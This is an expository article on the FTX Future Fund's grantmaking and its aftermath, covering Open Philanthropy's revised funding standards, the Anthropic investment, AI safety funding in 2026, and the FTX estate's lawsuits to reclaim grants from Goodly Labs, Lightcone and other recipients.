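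Regrantors told the fund that having a budget made them more ambitious, which the team found encouraging. One had become "much less complacent" and now asked how to make a good idea happen when nobody else was working on it.

Others thought the money was doing harm. In April 2022 George Rosenfeld warned on the EA Forum that free spending, especially on student groups, made effective altruism look bad to outsiders. He said it could also attract people who mainly wanted the money, and make it harder for members to think honestly about work that paid them well. MacAskill replied in May that extravagance was a real danger, but that a movement with this much money could do more damage by being too timid to spend it on large problems. He was on the Future Fund's team, so he was partly defending his own work.

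Two months before the fund opened, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had already argued that the study of existential risk relied too heavily on a few rich donors, and that researchers were afraid to criticise them. Alexander saw a related danger in impact markets, where investors would pay for charitable projects early and hope to sell the credit to a large funder later. He wrote that if the decisions of two or three funders could make investors rich, investors would try to gain influence over those funders, much as defence contractors do with the US military.

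The Future Fund partly addressed these worries by giving $100,000 in prize money to a contest for criticism of effective altruism and by letting more than 100 regrantors look for grants. This brought more people into the decisions but did not spread the financial risk, because every regrantor's budget depended on the same fortune.

### Higher standards after the collapse

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI. It still honoured existing commitments and considered small or urgent requests. It was also willing to consider funding FTX grantees who worked in its areas, and later opened a programme for those affected by the collapse.

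To decide how much stricter to be, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-related funders. They divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything above each possible cut-off. They then compared these totals with what Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its money had to last 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5 per cent, it could spend about 8 per cent of its starting capital each year for 20 years, or 5.5 per cent for 50 years, before the money ran out.

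*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* reports that about 40 per cent of Open Philanthropy's recent longtermist grants, measured by value, would clearly have met its new standard, and another 30 per cent would have met it under certain conditions. Open Philanthropy's best single guess was that 55 per cent would have met it.

FTX was only part of the reason. Open Philanthropy's available assets had also lost almost half their value during 2022 as share prices fell, and more people were applying for longtermist money. It still expected its total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects had lost their other funding.

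Applicants could not tell exactly where the new cutoff for funding was, because Open Philanthropy had defined it by comparison with particular grants and did not publish the ranking. A commenter who worked on starting new charities said this made it harder to found longtermist ones, since nobody could tell what would be funded. Others replied that publishing the tiers would lead readers to treat one grant's tier as a judgement of the whole organisation. Staff at Lightcone and the Atlas Fellowship, both of which had received Future Fund money, offered to have their tiers made public. The commenter from Atlas later withdrew his offer, partly because he did not trust readers to interpret the tiers correctly.

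The loss hurt small projects more than AI safety as a whole. The Long-Term Future Fund, a natural alternative for people who might have gone to a regrantor, was about $450,000 a month short in 2023. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AI safety about $30 million that year, more than in the previous four years combined. Open Philanthropy's AI teams had too few staff to assess grants, so more money alone would not have let them replace the Future Fund quickly. Berger (2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy's annual giving across all causes still passed $750 million.

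### The Anthropic stake

FTX's largest payment to an organisation concerned with AI safety was an investment in Anthropic, made separately from the Future Fund. In April 2022 Bankman-Fried and his colleagues led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, an AI company founded the year before by former OpenAI staff. They put in about $500 million, 25 times what the Future Fund had committed to AI by June, and FTX and Alameda received shares in return. The newsletter article on FTX's collapse lists this investment alongside the grants to Cornell and ARC, so a reader could easily add them together.

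FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in two parts in 2024, for $884 million in March and about $450 million in June. The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's creditors.

### AI safety funding in late 2026

Some single grants now match or exceed the Future Fund's whole AI programme. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given $36 million to the non-profit Redwood Research. Its $160 million grant to Resolution, the group that Timaeus joined, is larger than everything the Future Fund had committed to all causes by June 2022.

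Much more money for AI safety may be on the way. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. At that valuation, the company's pledge alone would be worth about $75 billion. Neither pledge is limited to AI safety, and most of the money has yet to reach any charity.

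Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American giving, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The projection covers all causes and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, objected that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors valued those companies.

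The field could again lose much of its funding in a single crash, though it now has more than one major donor. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had estimated the chance at 10 per cent, but that person would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily invested in AI, so their fortunes might fall at the same time as those of Anthropic's staff. Another commenter was less worried, because money for AI safety might matter much less if AI had stalled.

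## Where the money came from and what happened to the grants

Bankman-Fried had publicly promised that FTX would give at least 1 per cent of its fees to the FTX Foundation, and the Future Fund named him and three colleagues as the Foundation's donors. But lawyers for FTX's bankruptcy estate, which gathers what is left of the company to repay its creditors, allege that the Foundation's money came mainly from Alameda Research, which had mixed its own funds with FTX customers' deposits.

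The fees alone could not have paid for the fund. FTX's revenue in 2021 was about $1 billion, and 1 per cent of that would have been roughly $10 million a year. By June 2022 the Future Fund had committed $132 million.

### The Foundation's legal form

Chief Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware set out the estate's account in a February 2026 ruling, *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. The ruling concerned a lawsuit against Goodly Labs, one of the Foundation's grantees. The Foundation's US body was a non-profit corporation, and Bankman-Fried was its sole member. Members of a non-profit corporation have powers a little like those of shareholders, usually including the power to choose directors. The directors included the Foundation's chief executive and the four donors whom the estate calls the "FTX Insiders": Bankman-Fried,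 Ellison, Wang and Singh.

The University of California publicly asked about the Foundation in 2022 because of a rule on overheads. The Future Fund limited overhead payments to universities to 10 per cent of a project's direct costs, and the Irvine campus could accept this rate only with proof that the Foundation was tax-exempt. An administrator at Santa Cruz commented twice under the fund's announcement, several months apart, and another reader assumed that nobody had answered the first comment. Proof of tax exemption would not have shown where the money came from, but a list of members and directors would at least have shown how completely the donors controlled the Foundation.

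The Foundation paid Goodly $500,000 on 8 March 2022, eight days after the Future Fund opened, and $185,000 on 17 October. The first payment was probably the fund's regrant to Public Editor, Goodly's project for labelling misinformation and faulty reasoning in news articles. The estate alleges that each payment went from FTX companies' accounts through the Foundation to Goodly in a single day. If the Foundation usually paid its grants this way, it held little money of its own and could keep its promises only while FTX was able to send more.

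### The resignation and the unpaid grants

In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's balance sheet consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and some later reports date the resignation to that day.

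In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They expected many committed grants to go unpaid, and set up an email address to help grantees in a personal capacity.

When FTX collapsed, some grantees had hired staff or given up other work for money that never came. Others had received their grants and worried that they would have to return them. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters report, described researchers at leading universities in both positions. At least 20 of these researchers had received grants of more than $100,000 each, and the fund's announcements listed over $13 million for university-linked projects. The same summary wrongly describes the $132 million committed by June 2022 as already spent.

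The fund's website is not a reliable guide to what the fund paid. One reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, was on the site on 31 August 2022 but later disappeared. The reader asked the team what had happened to the grant but apparently got no answer.

Ellison, Wang and Singh pleaded guilty to criminal charges. In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He appealed, as FinanceFeeds' *FTX customers drop claims against Sam Bankman-Fried* reports, and a federal appeals court heard the case in November 2025.

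### Who knew what

Some effective altruists had distrusted Bankman-Fried for years. In 2018, after Alameda's first few months, many of its staff left at once. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among them, described their complaints in a comment under the resignation statement. The staff thought Bankman-Fried took extreme risks, had lost large sums, and did not properly separate Alameda's money from its investors'. He had also registered the company in his name alone, although his co-founders expected to share ownership.

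Former employees disagreed about parts of this. One wrote that there were many bad things to say about Bankman-Fried but "no elaborate conspiracy". Another, who posted as nbouscal, thought Vaughan's summary was overstated in places but broadly right. Nbouscal also said the popular story of Bankman-Fried's first fortune was misleading. In this account, Alameda made perhaps $10 million to $30 million from the gap between bitcoin prices in Japan and elsewhere, but lost nearly all of it through bad trades and mismanagement before the staff left.

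How far these complaints spread is harder to establish. The same former employee remembered telling at least a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, but expected they took this as exaggeration. Others had reportedly spoken to leaders of the movement, though nbouscal was not present and gave no names. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote that almost everyone he asked had told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied far more than most people. Many of them seemed afraid that Bankman-Fried would retaliate if he found out. A commenter who had asked some of the movement's leaders about him in 2021 got a much milder answer, that the break-up had been hard and that those who left thought they had been cheated.

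Habryka accepted a Future Fund grant anyway. He thought it was acceptable to take money from people he considered immoral, and that doing so would leave other funders with more money for other projects. According to him, nobody he spoke to had expected large-scale fraud.

Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. It hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known about the fraud. The finding covers two of the five people on the Future Fund's team, Beckstead and MacAskill, who had both been trustees. Effective Ventures published only this conclusion, citing confidentiality and legal privilege,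 so outsiders cannot judge how well the investigation handled the earlier warnings.

The estate sued Beckstead in 2023 but did not allege that he knew FTX was misusing customers' deposits. This is weak evidence in his favour, because the estate did not need that allegation to bring the case. A better reason to doubt that the fund's staff knew is that Bankman-Fried had nothing to gain by telling them. They could give away the money without knowing where it came from, and each extra person who knew would have made exposure more likely. The staff probably did not know about the theft, but they could still have heard enough about Bankman-Fried to ask harder questions about his money.

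### How an estate can reclaim a gift

People about to go bankrupt have a reason to move money out of their creditors' reach, for example by giving it to friends. US bankruptcy law therefore lets an estate undo some transfers from the two years before the bankruptcy, and state law often covers a longer period. The Future Fund made all its payments within those two years.

There are two main grounds for undoing a transfer. One is that the debtor made it with the intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud" creditors. Only the debtor's intent matters, so a charity that knew nothing about the fraud can still lose the money. The other applies whatever the debtor's intent, if the estate can show that the debtor was insolvent, or close to it, and did not get reasonably equivalent value in return. A gift usually brings the debtor nothing that creditors could use, so the main question is often whether the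 debtor was insolvent. A supplier who was paid in good faith can usually keep the money up to the value of the goods, but a charity can rarely use this defense because it has rarely sold its donor anything.

In 1998 Congress gave charities some protection, but only for donations by individuals, not companies. Habryka argued that extending it to corporations and foundations would improve it substantially. Another commenter replied that this would not have helped FTX's grantees, because the protection does not apply when the donor meant to defraud creditors. A shorter period for reclaiming gifts would not have helped Lightcone either, since all its FTX money had arrived within about seven months, and it would encourage the owners of a failing company to give its money away at the last minute.

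Habryka complained more broadly that charities can have to repay money they have already spent on the work the donor wanted, and he noted that some judges who ruled against charities had called for a change in the law. The other commenter answered that a charity at least got some work done with the money, while the victims of the fraud got nothing. This argument is strong when creditors face heavy losses, but it became somewhat weaker in FTX's case in October 2024, when the court approved a plan to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts in November 2022, plus interest. Many customers still felt short-changed because cryptocurrency prices had risen a great deal since then.

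### The ruling on Goodly Labs

The estate sued Goodly on 8 November 2024, three days before the deadline for such lawsuits. The FTX Recovery Trust, which took over the estate's claims under the repayment plan, continued the case. Goodly asked the court to dismiss it without a trial.

Goodly mainly argued that the money had come from the Foundation, which had never gone bankrupt. A federal appeals court had held in 2020 that an estate cannot use these laws to recover property that did not belong to the bankrupt company. Owens accepted the rule but thought the trust had alleged enough to show that the money was really FTX's. According to the complaint, the same insiders controlled the companies and the Foundation, they had filled the Foundation's accounts mainly with mixed customer money, and each payment had passed through the Foundation in a day. The trust argued in the alternative that the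 Foundation was FTX's alter ego, meaning the two were so entangled that a court should treat them as one. Owens found enough in the complaint to support that theory too.

Goodly also argued that nothing connected its grants to the fraud. Owens disagreed, reasoning that donations improved the reputations of Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, which helped them hide the fraud and attract investors. New investment could then help replace the money they had taken from customers' accounts. This reasoning would apply to almost any grant the Foundation announced, whatever the recipient did with the money, so the ruling could matter to other grantees.

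Owens dismissed the trust's separate claim for unjust enrichment, which was that it would be unfair for Goodly to keep the money. Under Delaware law such a claim usually requires some wrongdoing or mistake, and the trust had not alleged that Goodly did anything wrong or knew about the fraud. Owens gave the trust 30 days to ask for permission to amend the claim. The fraudulent-transfer claims continued despite Goodly's apparent innocence.

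At this stage of a case, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Owens therefore decided only that the trust would have a valid claim if it could prove its allegations. Bankman-Fried's conviction makes the general account of the fraud much easier to prove. But the trust would still have to show that the $685,000 belonged to FTX companies and, for the claims based on intent, that the insiders gave it away to further the fraud.

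### What the grantees returned

Few grantees' cases reached a court ruling. A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that FTX companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, including many outside the Future Fund. According to a summary by Open Philanthropy, the estate had by then collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. Its lawyers started with the largest donations, worked down, and concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing. They did not specify the cutoff, and many people with grants of under $50,000 had received letters asking for the money back.

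Effective Ventures returned the most of any grantee whose settlement is known. Its two charities paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and the Foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was about $4.3 million, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024). If the examiner's total included both payments, Effective Ventures accounted for almost two fifths of it. Effective Ventures said the money had come either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to its use for the settlement. It then began to turn the projects it housed into independent organisations, partly because the collapse had shown the risks of keeping so many in one legal structure. BERI, a non-profit that supports university research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money through a settlement.

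Lightcone could not do the same, because it had already spent or committed most of the roughly $4 million it had received in grants. Habryka offered the estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 Lightcone had left in assets and cash. He said the estate rejected this without a counter-offer. He had earlier left some of the estate's messages unanswered on the advice of several lawyers, and he came to think that not replying was a mistake.

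In May 2024 the estate sued Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality, the charity legally responsible for Lightcone. The estate also wanted $1 million that FTX had put down as a deposit when Lightcone bought a hotel in Berkeley. Habryka replied that Lightcone had never owned this money, which was still with the escrow company. The purchase had closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and the escrow company could not reach North Dimension, the firm due to get the deposit back. North Dimension was an Alameda company whose bank account had taken in FTX customers' deposits.

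The two sides settled later in 2024. Habryka wrote in Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that Lightcone had returned about half of its Future Fund money and spent another 15 per cent of it on legal fees. On grants of $4 million, that would be about $2 million to the estate, nearly three times the first offer, and $600,000 to lawyers. Jaan Tallinn and an organisation linked to his Survival and Flourishing Fund provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, mostly as an advance on later donations. Tallinn planned to halve his future gifts to Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million.

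Customers had also given money to FTX's charity. Geoghegan (2025), in *Judge Denies Charitable Donation Claim In FTX Ch. 11*, reported that the bankruptcy court rejected a former customer's claim for nearly $700,000 over donated funds.

### The life-science lawsuit and the "dystopian" grants

In July 2023 the estate sued to recover $71.5 million that had gone to life-science companies. The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M* (2023) reports the estate's claim that the money served Bankman-Fried's "personal aggrandizement" and was meant to win him political influence. Most of it had gone through Latona, a Bahamian non-profit that Bankman-Fried set up in May 2022. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former Jane Street colleague, ran it for him. The defendants included both men, Latona, six companies and Beckstead, whom the estate sued as a former director of the Foundation.

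Beckstead and five of the companies reached a tentative deal that autumn, according to *TOGETHER Files 2 extra*, a newsletter article based on court filings. Latona would hand over its shares and other rights in those companies, and the estate would drop its remaining claims against them, Latona, Rheingans-Yoo and Beckstead. Latona and Rheingans-Yoo denied all the allegations. The sixth company, Platform Life Sciences, did not join the deal. It ran a large trial of existing drugs as treatments for Covid-19 and had received $53.25 million, about three quarters of the total. It argued that a US court had no power over a Canadian company, but the judge rejected this argument in *Alameda Research Ltd. & FTX Trading Ltd. v. Platform Life Sciences, Inc* (2023).

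In a second lawsuit, filed against the four insiders a day after the first, the estate called the Foundation's projects "frequently misguided and sometimes dystopian". Its examples included a $30,000 grant for a book on how to work out "humans' utility functions" and $400,000 for animated YouTube videos about effective altruism (Schwartz 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried's brother included on FTX Foundation memo about buying an island*). The estate also cited a memo about buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building a bunker there, so that effective altruists could survive a disaster that killed more than half of humanity. The estate said an officer of the Foundation had exchanged the memo with Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel. Gabriel's lawyer replied that his client had only received a link to it, and had not asked for it, written it or passed it on.

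These examples are weak evidence about the Foundation's grants as a whole. A utility function is a standard way to describe someone's preferences, and economists and philosophers have written about the idea for generations. The two grants came to $430,000, about 0.3 per cent of what the Future Fund alone had committed by June 2022. The Nauru memo is much stranger, but it was a proposal, and the Foundation never bought the island. The estate also had a legal reason to make the spending sound worthless, because its case was stronger if FTX had received nothing of value for the money.

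### A bonus for charity

The tentative deal of 2023 depended on the estate recognising Rheingans-Yoo's claim for $993,611 in unpaid salary and bonus, which the estate disputed. He wanted $650,000 of his bonus to go to charity. In 2025 he intended it for Manifold for Charity, the legal entity behind Manifund, and later for 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for people who volunteer for medical trials. The trust opposed the donation, and Rheingans-Yoo accused it of a "vendetta" against him.

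Owens ruled for him on 20 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026) reports that she found the trust had no credible basis for its opposition. Sullivan's *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (2026) reports that she also said the trust's efforts had harmed everyone involved, and that the trust faced sanctions. Two days after the ruling, the trust gave notice that it would appeal to a federal district court.
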